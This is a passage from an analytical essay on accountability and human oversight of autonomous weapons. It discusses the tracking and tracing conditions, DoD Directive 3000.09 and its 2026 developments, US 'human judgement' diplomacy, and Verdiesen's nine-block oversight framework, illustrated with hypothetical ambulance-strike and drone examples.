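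Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

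The munition failed the tracking condition. The commander had a reason to destroy radars and a stronger reason to spare ambulances, but the munition could respond only to the first. Its seeker measured only radio emissions, so the fact that the vehicle was an ambulance did not affect the munition's behaviour.

Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts were different. Every earlier launch therefore failed the condition too, even those that hit only radars, because the same software would have attacked an ambulance had one driven by. This is useful because it means a tester could discover the failure before anyone died.

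A human at the console is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. An operator who sees only the symbol for a radar does not improve tracking, whereas a seeker that recognised medical vehicles would improve it even with nobody watching. People can also improve tracking without changing the weapon. If the commander checks the ambulance routes before choosing the search area, facts about ambulances influence where the munition flies.

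It is harder to say whose reasons count. The designer, the commander and the minister may want different things, and a weapon that carried out a murderous commander's wishes would still track that commander's reasons. The word "moral" in the condition presumably excludes this case, but then the condition needs an independent standard, such as humanitarian law, to determine which reasons are relevant.

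Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. Suppose the designer knew that the software confused some civilian transmitters with radars, but didn't know where the armed forces would use it. Suppose the commander knew that ambulances used the road, but believed that the munition attacked only radars. Nobody had all the understanding that tracing requires. But if the manual described the weakness, the commander was in a position to understand it, and the strike traces back to the commander. An armed force can therefore greatly improve tracing by passing test results on to the people who order launches.

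The traced person could give an informative account of the strike, and it would be fair to ask them for one, but the tracing condition does not give anybody the right to ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later argued that designing for meaningful human control could address all four of their responsibility gaps. That seems plausible for the culpability gap, because the traced person cannot easily plead ignorance. It is less plausible for the public accountability gap, which will remain if the person who understands the weapon works for a contractor that no parliament can summon.

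### What the human is for

In 2020, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini identified three roles that the human in charge of a weapon should play. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians. As an *accountability attractor*, the human ensures that someone meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon's use breaks the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

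An operator with clear video and a working abort key could fill all three roles. If her video freezes, she can no longer act as a fail-safe, but her name is still on the launch record and she may still attract accountability, which would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini's accountability role is stricter, since a person who could not have known about the ambulance would not normally meet the legal conditions for guilt. Even in this stricter sense, the role only identifies a possible defendant, and someone else has to provide a court.

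Ekelhof argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the operator and the weapon, because armed forces spread control over a long targeting process. Planners set objectives, analysts develop targets, lawyers and commanders approve them, and others choose the munition. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target and may know little about why it was selected. If meaningful control required the pilot to have all the relevant knowledge, much ordinary bombing would not meet that standard.

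This is a strong objection to any standard that examines only the final step in the process. It also affects accountability, because an inquiry that questions only the pilot, or only the munition's operator, will learn very little of what happened. But a process can give dozens of people some control over an attack without giving any of them enough to prevent a mistake.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

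The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original, as he mentions in his commentary on the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). Horowitz ran the office responsible for the revision and told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Scharre and Horowitz also proposed the three components of meaningful human control, so they shaped both that concept and its main rival, the US policy. The concept and the policy have more in common than diplomatic statements suggest.

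The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, set the same standard. Because the standard applies to design, a weapon can meet it even if a particular commander exercises no judgement. The 2023 directive separately requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

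The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon. A former official explained in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had thought it did, while campaigners outside imagined a secret stockpile of killer robots, and that this confusion alone justified a rewrite. The directive also does not require a human to approve each target. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong, or at least very imprecise, because the directive also covers autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

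A homing munition counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target, such as a model of tank, is not specific enough. The munition in the ambulance case was searching for any air-defence radar in a hundred square kilometres, so it would be autonomous and would need special approval from senior officials.

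### The senior review as oversight before use

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before the armed forces can field it, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or environment change substantially, it must go through both reviews again. Several of the things the officials must verify are relevant to the ambulance.

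| Requirement | When officials verify it | What it would involve for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | Before development | It breaks off or asks the operator if it cannot finish within 40 minutes and the set area |
| An account of risks to non-targets | Before development | Someone considers what else emits signals like a radar's |
| Realistic testing, including enemy countermeasures | Plans before development, results before fielding | Testers try civilian transmitters and decoys |
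| Legal review | Preliminary before development, complete before fielding | Lawyers check it against the law of war |
| Understandable displays and adequate training | Before fielding | The operator knows how little the radar symbol is based on |
| Monitoring and rapid reprogramming | Before fielding | A new type of ambulance radio leads to new tests and a software update |

This is much more specific than any definition of meaningful human control. It also covers most of what tracking requires, because the officials must ask how the weapon would behave around things it should not attack. A diligent review would probably have found the flaw that killed the ambulance crew.

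Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department decides what is acceptable. Simpson and Müller's condition for a tolerable failure rate is stricter, requiring that the risk to civilians be as low as is technologically feasible.

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, though not from testing or legal review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. Patriot in its automatic mode fits this description well. This exemption is understandable, because such weapons defend a limited area and people are poor at intercepting salvos by hand, but it would include the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

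The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the review.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the policy binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it can miss software that proposes targets for humans to approve, although a mistake in that software can kill just as many people as one in a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would rather tighten the existing categories, which people often conflate.

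The three officials can question a weapons programme, judge it and refuse approval but, like a legal adviser before a launch, they review a plan rather than an account of a strike. They belong to the same department as the people they review, and the working group that supports them consists entirely of federal employees and serving officers. In de Wet's terms, this is vertical oversight with no independent body.

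After a weapon enters service, Directive 3000.09 requires the department to collect data, watch for changes in the environment and retest altered software. It does not require anyone to investigate or explain an unintended engagement. A separate directive on the law of war requires units to report possible violations, but an honest mistake about a transmitter might not count as one. The department could therefore respond to the ambulance strike with only a software update and still comply with Directive 3000.09.

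### Developments up to December 2026

The 2023 text was due for replacement in 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.)

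The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI. One of its four "pillars" is called accountability, but the obligations under it concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. Commanders are to remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting those obligations, none of which covers foreigners whom a weapon kills by mistake. The memorandum also expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

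Congress might go further. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the judgement standard and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require weapons to have methods for intervention or termination and to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS adds that the department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

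Of these American measures, the reporting duty would come closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a congressional committee can question officials, publish its conclusions and cut a programme's funding. A similar legislative text, ETO AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted. However, reports alone only provide information. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what was going into the revised directive, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him.

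The Senate draft also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to apply the strict testing rules effectively.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January. Congress must authorise any new combatant command, and the Senate Armed Services Committee says the Senate bill would do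 so. The memo suggests that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

A single commander would at least make it clearer whom to ask about the training and doctrine behind a bad strike. But the command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces rapidly and cheaply, which gives its commander a strong interest in quick approvals. The 2023 directive requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons only in the ways reviewers approved. The senior review would therefore be an important check on the new command, if the revised directive keeps it.

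### Judgement or control

American diplomats have resisted the word "control" in Geneva for years. In March 2026, while more than 70 states supported a binding standard, the US delegation rejected "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The best argument for the American position is in a 2018 US working paper, which concluded that judgement matters more than the degree of manual control. An operator might control every function of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, and so exercise hardly any judgement. A commander might think hard about a target and then use an automated weapon to carry out that decision more precisely than a person could.

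Other reasons are more practical. The United States maintains that humanitarian law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, so no new standard is needed. It also objects that a fixed threshold could not suit both a system that shoots down drones and a munition that circles over a city, and that it would hamper American forces against enemies who ignored it. Finally, it argues that focusing too much on technical control can obscure the principle that commanders and operators are accountable for the use of force.

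The 2018 argument shows that control is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. Suppose the commander in the ambulance case had studied the maps, consulted the hospital and chosen the search area carefully. The ambulance would still have driven into it in the twenty-fifth minute, and good judgement at launch would not have given the commander a way to recall the munition. This is a reason to require both judgement and control, as the UN's draft text does with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

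Critics mostly object that the American standard is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the directive, and the Arms Control Association said the same year that the Defense Department had again left "appropriate levels" undefined. American officials reply that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. That reply is reasonable. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", and supporters of "meaningful human control" have not agreed on a definition either.

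The vagueness makes accountability in particular harder, because a forum needs a clear standard to judge conduct by. A board of inquiry could easily find that a commander exceeded a 40-minute limit, but it would struggle to find that a commander exercised less than an "appropriate" level of judgement. "Good faith" might excuse a commander who sincerely never thought to ask about ambulances, although the word "care" counts against excusing them, since sincere people can be careless.

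The Lieber Institute's contributors think that the flexible standard could become a formality in a long war. They believe this happened to human approval of the targets that Israel's software generated in Gaza. They recommend minimum procedures for reviewing targets, weapons that can better explain their outputs, and stricter control for high-risk functions. Set procedures would also give a forum specific questions to ask, such as whether the operator looked at the target for the required time.

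### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States has also promoted its approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. It covers all military uses of AI, including software that only proposes targets.

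The declaration's accountability principle is that military use of AI "needs to be accountable", which includes using it within "a responsible human chain of command and control". It also says that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems such as weapons, that training should help people avoid automation bias, and that defence personnel should be able to audit the methods and data behind a system.

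The principle therefore treats a chain of command as a means of achieving accountability. The munition's operator answers to the commander, and the commander to a superior, who can ask questions and impose penalties. This does provide organisational accountability, but a state can comply without any forum outside the hierarchy, even though the superior may have approved the search area. The declaration gives parliament, the courts, the ambulance crew's families and other states no right to demand an explanation.

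### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. A commander sets out an operation's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under the proposal, some of those subordinates would be machines acting on their own within the commander's intent. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that commanders leave advance instructions for a range of situations, much as patients do for their medical care.

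Hepworth and colleagues make three main objections to meaningful human control. It depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. It slows decisions, which defeats one purpose of automation. And it seems paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then forbid it to act autonomously. These are fair criticisms of a rule that an operator must always watch and be able to intervene, which is roughly how they define the term. They apply much less to the tracking and tracing conditions, which a weapon without a radio link could in principle satisfy.

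Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an unarmed robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle cannot get its message through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this once contact resumes. They present this as mission command working well, and for a medical evacuation it probably is.

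A weapon that put its commander's intent above its commander's limits would be alarming. Suppose jamming cuts a radar-hunting munition off from its operator just as a radar drives 300 metres beyond the munition's permitted area. Such a weapon might follow the radar, although the limits were the main protection for people outside the area. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to break off the attack or obtain further input from the operator.

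The proposal shifts the focus of accountability from the individual operator to the whole military unit, and relies on armed forces' existing doctrine and regulations. Hepworth and colleagues deny that an accountability gap exists, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's deployment. This means there are always people who can be questioned, but it doesn't establish that any of them is required to answer. Dutch researchers have made the related criticism that control standards neglect the institutions that govern a weapon's use.

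The proposal has one advantage. The Australian doctrine it draws on lists accountability among the things that make someone a commander, so a commander who delegates to a machine would still have to account to superiors for its actions. But mission command among humans also relies on subordinates who can explain why they departed from the plan. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and want the machines' outputs to be transparent and explainable instead. If those outputs are obscure, the commander can justify the intent, the limits and the decision to delegate, but can only guess at the reasons for the strike.

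## The Dutch framework for comprehensive human oversight

Meaningful human control and rival concepts mostly concern commanders, operators and their weapons. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that accountability also depends on the institutions that supervise these people, and presents a framework for finding where such supervision is missing. The work is a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, supported by the Royal Netherlands Army. Verdiesen developed the framework with the AI researcher Virginia Dignum and with Filippo Santoni de Sio, one of the two philosophers who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions. Verdiesen's main claim is that combining technical, human and institutional controls "may ensure solid controllability and accountability" for what autonomous weapons do.

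### From accountability to oversight

The framework is based on the argument that accountability is a form of backward-looking responsibility, that giving an account requires some control, and that holding someone to account requires oversight.

Verdiesen supports the claim about accountability by combining van de Poel's classification of responsibility with Bovens's definition of accountability as an account given to a forum. She uses this combination to show that the many scholars who warn of an "accountability gap" created by autonomous weapons often mean a gap in blame or criminal liability, which is a separate problem.

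The claim that giving an account requires control is largely an assumption. Koppell, Lupia, Bovens and others whom Verdiesen cites discuss the power that a principal or a forum has over the person who answers to it, but the claim depends on that person's power over the weapon. The first kind of power can exist without the second. For example, a parliament can force out a minister who had no way to recall the munition.

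The claim is also too strong as a general rule. The operator whose video froze had no effective control at the end, yet she gave the board a good account. It is more plausible that somebody must have controlled something that mattered, such as the launch or the search area, because otherwise there would be no decision to justify.

Verdiesen supports the claim about oversight mostly by citing other scholars who say that holding an actor accountable requires an oversight mechanism. The thesis also reports that oversight in a political system can improve policies and make them more legitimate. Those are good reasons to want oversight, but they do not show that accountability is impossible without it. De Wet, whom Verdiesen also cites for the claim, treats oversight and accountability as equivalent, which would make the claim true by definition.

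A better argument in the thesis is that without independent monitoring of a weapon in use, a forum cannot confirm that events happened as the people involved describe them. If the commander tells the board that the munition stayed inside the permitted area, the board needs another source to check this against. The argument is persuasive, although a sealed flight recorder might work as well as a human observer.

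Verdiesen also explains why meaningful human control is not enough. The word "control" means different things in different fields, the literature offers no consistent concept that armed forces could use, and nobody can directly control an autonomous weapon after launch. "Oversight" is ambiguous too, since the thesis uses it for supervision before an attack, monitoring during it and review afterwards. But Verdiesen is right that most attempts to make meaningful human control more precise concentrate on how people interact with machines, and few specify who should supervise those people.

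### Three accountability gaps

Verdiesen divides the obstacles to accountability into three layers, following a model of cyberspace that Van den Berg published in 2015. The technical layer is the machine, the socio-technical layer is people using the machine, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. Each layer can have its own accountability gap.

A *technical accountability gap* exists if a system's design prevents people from retrieving information about its decisions. Suppose the munition stored its signal measurements only on board, and the explosion destroyed them. The operator could report that the munition had hit an ambulance, but no one could explain why.

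In a *socio-technical accountability gap*, the information exists, but the people who must explain what happened lack the skill or knowledge to interpret it. The munition might have sent back a complete file of measurements, and a radar engineer could have seen from them that the ambulance's signal matched no known radar. An operator who had learned only what the symbols on her screen meant could not have explained this to a board. Verdiesen adds that operators may also lack the motivation to interpret a system's behaviour if no one is likely to ask them about it.

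A *governance accountability gap* exists if no institution presses operators, commanders or engineers to account for their actions, even though they are able to. In this version of the case, the operator understands the file and the commander remembers how the search area was chosen, but no board meets and no regulation requires a report. Verdiesen observes that people at lower levels also lose protection when such an institution is missing. This fits Elish's worry about moral crumple zones, because a forum that hears a full account can clear an operator whom others blame.

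In the technical and socio-technical gaps, people cannot give a meaningful account, whereas in the governance gap they are under no pressure to give one. Separating the gaps is useful because each has a different remedy. A ministry might need to buy munitions that transmit their data, train its operators better, or set up a board with the power to summon them. Spending on one remedy can achieve little if another gap remains open.

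Verdiesen's link between the socio-technical gap and van de Poel's capacity condition is doubtful. The condition requires a person to be a moral agent, and an operator who cannot read a signal file is still one. She lacks expertise, and a forum could properly ask why the armed forces put her at the console without it.

### Nine blocks and the Dutch instruments

The framework combines the three layers with three phases: before, during and after deployment. This produces nine blocks, each of which should contain some means of control or oversight. Verdiesen first filled them with mechanisms from the academic literature and then looked for matching instruments in the Dutch armed forces. The table shows the mechanisms and instruments for existing weapons.

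| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | **1.** Supervision in advance: a mission mandate from the UN or NATO | **2.** Nothing in the literature; in Dutch practice, the targeting process | **3.** Review: an evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | **4.** *Ex ante* control: rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | **5.** Ongoing control: a forward air controller | **6.** *Ex post* control, or accountability: an after-action report |
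| Technical | **7.** Input: the weapon control status | **8.** Feedback: the guidance of some missiles | **9.** Output: a battle damage assessment |

Suppose a Dutch aircraft bombs a bunker during an international mission. Before the troops left home, the UN or NATO issued a mandate that described their tasks but contained nothing specific about the use of weapons. The rules of engagement, which are based on the mandate, specify when the crew may use force. These rules limit the options for the weapon control status, which determines how freely the crew may fire.

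The bunker becomes a target through a six-phase process. Military staff start from the commander's intent, develop possible targets, and analyse which forces could attack them. The commander then decides and assigns forces, the unit plans and carries out the attack, and staff assess the result. During the attack, a forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto their targets, can have different levels of control over the bomb's release. Some guided missiles keep correcting their course, but according to Verdiesen most weapons have no feedback loop after launch.

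Afterwards, a battle damage assessment establishes whether the attack had the intended effect and what collateral damage it caused. This information goes into an after-action report, which Dutch forces file after every use of a weapon and send through the military police to the public prosecutor. When the mission ends, the government sends parliament an evaluation and publishes it online. The evaluation mentions the rules of engagement and how many times Dutch forces used their weapons. Sometimes there is another evaluation five years later, but only if the government asks for one. (The Dutch airstrike on Hawija in Iraq in 2015 was a severe test of these arrangements.)

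The after-action report is the most promising instrument for accountability in Bovens's sense, because it goes to a prosecutor who is outside the military chain of command and can ask questions and bring charges. But the armed forces write both the report and the damage assessment it relies on. If their assessment of the ambulance strike had mistakenly recorded one destroyed radar, the prosecutor would have read that the strike was successful.

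Earlier blocks also depend on later ones. Armed forces can change their rules of engagement in response to after-action reports, and Verdiesen believes they do this fairly often. Findings from the final evaluation seldom influence the next mandate, perhaps because the evaluation is national and the mandate comes from an international organisation. Verdiesen recommends using these findings to inform the next mandate but recognises that one country would struggle to get its conclusions into a document that many countries negotiate.

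None of the nine Dutch instruments covers a weapon's design, testing or purchase, so the table has no place for the designer and the legal reviewer in the ambulance case. This is odd, because Verdiesen's argument for a governance layer draws on Pesch's complaint that engineers have no clearly defined forum. The thesis later adds legal reviews of weapons, but as a way to act on lessons from earlier attacks.

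### What autonomy changes

Most of the instruments in the "before" and "after" columns would still work with an autonomous weapon, but there are problems in the middle column. People would still set the weapon's targets and limits under the rules of engagement, assess the damage, and report to the prosecutor and parliament. Verdiesen considers the existing instruments sufficient to limit whether, where and for how long armed forces use such weapons.

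Executive autonomy removes the mechanism on which Block 5 relies. A forward air controller can influence what a pilot does during an attack, but a weapon with executive autonomy makes such choices itself, as the munition did when it selected the ambulance's signal.

Block 2 lacks an independent institution that monitors the weapon during its use. Verdiesen thinks this weakens the blocks around it. Nobody supervises any ongoing control that exists. After the attack, no institution can use its own observations to confirm the military's account, so the after-action report is harder to check. Any mistakes in that report then carry over into the final review.

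The gap in block 5 partly follows from the thesis's definition of an autonomous weapon, which comes from two Dutch government advisory bodies. Under this definition, people deploy the weapon knowing that they cannot stop an attack once it has started, so they have no ongoing control. The American definition can also include weapons with an abort key, whose operators might fill block 5 to some extent. Verdiesen allows for systems that respond to operators, but leaves open how well anyone could supervise them given their speed and complexity. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that effective supervision depends at least as much on what operators know as on whether they have an abort key.

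Autonomy does not cause the gap in block 2. Verdiesen's literature review had already left that block empty. In Dutch practice the targeting process fills it, but that process is the armed forces' own planning procedure, and the thesis acknowledges that no independent institution monitors it. When Verdiesen turns to autonomous weapons, the targeting process no longer counts, because the block now requires an independent monitor. By that standard, the block was also empty for airstrikes by human pilots.

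Autonomy can still make this gap more serious. A pilot and a forward air controller can each tell an inquiry what they saw, and any conflicts between their accounts may help investigators. If nobody watches an autonomous weapon's attack, investigators may have only the weapon's log and the wreckage.

### The Glass Box method and a surveillance drone

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) proposed filling both blocks with the Glass Box method. Aler Tubella and other researchers had developed the method in 2019 to monitor AI systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It checks only a system's inputs and outputs.

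The framework starts with an interpretation stage, in which people turn a value into norms and the norms into testable requirements. For a drone, the value might be lawfulness, one norm might be to stay inside the area of operation, and the matching requirement might be that every recorded GPS position lies within certain coordinates. In that context, meeting the requirement "counts as" respecting the norm, and respecting the norm counts towards fulfilling the value. People must repeat this for each new context because a norm that suits one mission may not suit another.

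In the observation stage, a person or a computer tests each requirement. Some tests have a yes-or-no answer, while others need statistical analysis. The results then go back up the hierarchy. A single GPS position outside the coordinates shows that the drone broke the norm, and therefore that the mission did not fully respect the value.

Verdiesen and colleagues give two reasons for treating the drone as a black box. Its software often belongs to a manufacturer that will not let others inspect it, and the people who check a flight may not have the training to understand it. The method therefore works despite the technical accountability gap but does not close it, since it can establish that the drone left its area but not why.

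The researchers simulated the process for an unarmed military surveillance drone. They used Coloured Petri Nets, a modelling language in which tokens move between states as events occur, and based the steps on conversations with experts at the Dutch defence ministry and an American drone manual. The drone had to stay inside its area of operation and avoid both a restricted zone and a place where an enemy might jam its signals.

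Before the simulated flight, the process checks for a map and suitable weather. It then checks whether the boundaries for all three norms are available, calculates a route, and requests approval and a drone. If something is missing, the process loops back until someone supplies it. After the flight, a person compares the drone's path with the planned route and the three norms, and records any violation in a debriefing report.

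The simulation, which the researchers call a toy example, shows that people can set criteria before a flight and check afterwards whether the drone met them, without understanding its software. But it adds little to the middle column of the framework's diagram, which covers deployment. The diagram places the observation stage there, whereas the simulation's checks take place after the drone has landed. The researchers assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone in flight, and they acknowledge that nobody could therefore detect violations or intervene during the flight.

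Verdiesen's thesis also maps this example onto Bovens's terms, with the drone as the actor and the mission debriefing as the forum. But the drone cannot be the actor, and the thesis itself quotes a UN principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The actor should be whoever planned or approved the flight.

The ambulance strike would have passed all three of the drone's tests, because the munition stayed within its area and entered no forbidden zone. Catching the mistake would have required a norm about the target, such as "strike only radars", and a way to test it, such as photographs of the wreckage. The method could then have revealed the violation without access to the software. Its usefulness depends heavily on people thinking of the right norms beforehand, and this dependence is also the main weakness of *ex ante* control.

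### From one attack to the next

The one-page abstract *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022) deferred the question of how findings from a review would change the norms for the next deployment. The thesis answers it with a scheme that Gigler and other researchers based on World Bank projects. The scheme requires an institution to decide what the feedback is for, who gives it and who acts on it, when, with what tools, and in what institutional setting.

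A parliament, a court, an auditing committee or a professional body would supply the findings. A weapon review committee of the kind that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol implies would then make sure the armed forces acted on them. At least nine countries, including the Netherlands, have procedures for such reviews, though these differ. Verdiesen recommends an international standard, with more frequent reviews for autonomous weapons than the usual one before purchase. This is probably the most practical proposal in the thesis, because it gives an existing body a reason to review a weapon again after something has gone wrong.

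The proposal excludes social accountability because the public cannot formally judge or punish anyone. The families of the ambulance crew would therefore have no direct way to give feedback, even though the thesis elsewhere recommends including representatives of citizens and non-governmental organisations in the process.

Verdiesen illustrates the feedback process with an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear a road of bombs. The drone finds three people behind a rock, aiming weapons at the soldiers. Its facial recognition software identifies them as members of an opposing group with 99 per cent confidence, and it attacks. A review later finds that the software's confidence was 100 per cent for two of them but only 97 per cent for the third. An outside auditing committee discovers that the drone had applied the 99 per cent threshold to the average, (97 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 99,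 instead of to each person. Engineers correct the requirement, and the weapon review committee examines the drone before anyone uses it again.

If the confidence scores are accurate and independent probabilities, the chance of misidentifying at least one of the three people is 3 per cent. If the software had been exactly 99 per cent confident about each of them, that chance would have been almost the same, at 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97 per cent. But averaging the scores allows all of the risk to fall on one person. In a group of ten, it would allow an attack on someone whom the software had a 10 per cent chance of misidentifying, provided it was certain about the other nine. As in Lenman's example of unequal risks, one person can have a strong complaint against a rule that looks acceptable for the group.

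The auditors would find and correct an important error, which is good oversight and improves the drone. But this does not necessarily produce accountability, because nobody in the example has to explain who chose the average, why testing missed the error, or whether facial recognition was a sound basis for killing someone.

### The interviews and the expert panel

The thesis includes some empirical work, though little of it tests the framework. Verdiesen interviewed a professor about the framework's academic relevance, and an aerospace researcher and two air force drone operators about how drone missions work. For a larger exercise, Verdiesen invited 33 experts to consider which values matter when armed forces use an autonomous weapon. Fourteen took part in one of two online discussions, and Verdiesen obtained 12 usable sets of answers. An earlier pilot with eight researchers produced no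 usable results because of a flaw in the questionnaires.

The participants ranked several things the armed drone from the road-clearing example might do when it found the people behind the rock. They then listed and discussed the values at stake and ranked the options again. Their first choice was for the drone only to warn the soldiers, followed by two options in which it asked permission to attack, and then two in which it attacked automatically. The statement that no option was acceptable ranked last.

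After the discussion, the only change in the overall order was that the group now preferred an automatic attack with facial recognition to one without it. Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find such options. The evidence for this is thin, because no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, and most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. With only 12 people, a couple of changed answers could swap two adjacent options.

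The panel more consistently preferred options that left the decision to a person, which came first in both rounds. In the discussion, a computer vision specialist thought that 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain, while military participants took it as a sign that the drone was more reliable. A board of inquiry could face the same disagreement if an operator justified an attack by quoting the software's confidence.

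Verdiesen asked four other experts to comment on the panel's results, and the two who replied said they could use the results in their own work. The panel named accountability and responsibility among the relevant values, but Verdiesen took the simulated drone's norms from existing military practice, not from the panel's answers. The exercise therefore cannot show whether the full process, from values to a review of an attack, would work.

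### Whether an outside body could watch a strike in time

The thesis calls an oversight instrument for block 2 crucial but does not design one. The ambulance case shows how hard it would be to use the obvious candidate, an inspector who watches each attack live. The munition struck about six minutes after the ambulance entered the area. In that time, an inspector would have had to learn that the ambulance was there, realise that its transmitter resembled a radar, and persuade someone to act. Without a link to the munition, even that would have achieved nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute, and a distant inspector would hardly have known more than they did.

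An inspector who could stop attacks would also share control over them. If the inspector saw the ambulance and hesitated, a board would want to question the inspector along with the operator and commander. Another body would then have to provide oversight.

The framework sometimes uses "deployment" to mean the flight of one weapon and sometimes an entire mission, which can last for years. An outside body has little chance of supervising a 40-minute flight, but it could supervise a mission between attacks. Inspectors could receive the launch records and signal data every day, compare them with photographs of what the munitions had hit, and suspend the use of any type of munition that kept making the same mistake.

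Inspectors could also secure the records as they came in, without trying to influence any attack. This would address Verdiesen's best argument for independent monitoring, because a forum would have evidence not selected by the unit under investigation.

### Whether secrecy would permit it

Inspectors would need to see rules of engagement, intelligence about targets, and test results that armed forces normally keep secret. The thesis cites a 2010 report to the UN in which Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, described an "accountability vacuum" around targeted killings. States had not disclosed what safeguards they used, and outsiders could not verify the legality of a killing or the intelligence behind it.

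Secrecy is a weaker objection to a national inspectorate than to an international one. A state can give its own inspectors security clearance, as it does for other officials, and let them report in confidence to a parliamentary committee. The public and the victims' families would then have to trust a summary, which is much less than a public account but more than they get when only the armed forces have seen the evidence.

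Access to allies' evidence is a harder problem. Dutch forces usually fight in coalitions, and the intelligence behind a target may belong to another country. The United States could refuse to show its intelligence to a Dutch inspector, much as it kept its personnel away from British inquests. A government would have the most influence over this before it committed its troops, when it could make inspectors' access to evidence a condition of joining the mission. The solution to a problem in block 2 would then belong in block 1.

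### Whether the framework "may ensure" accountability

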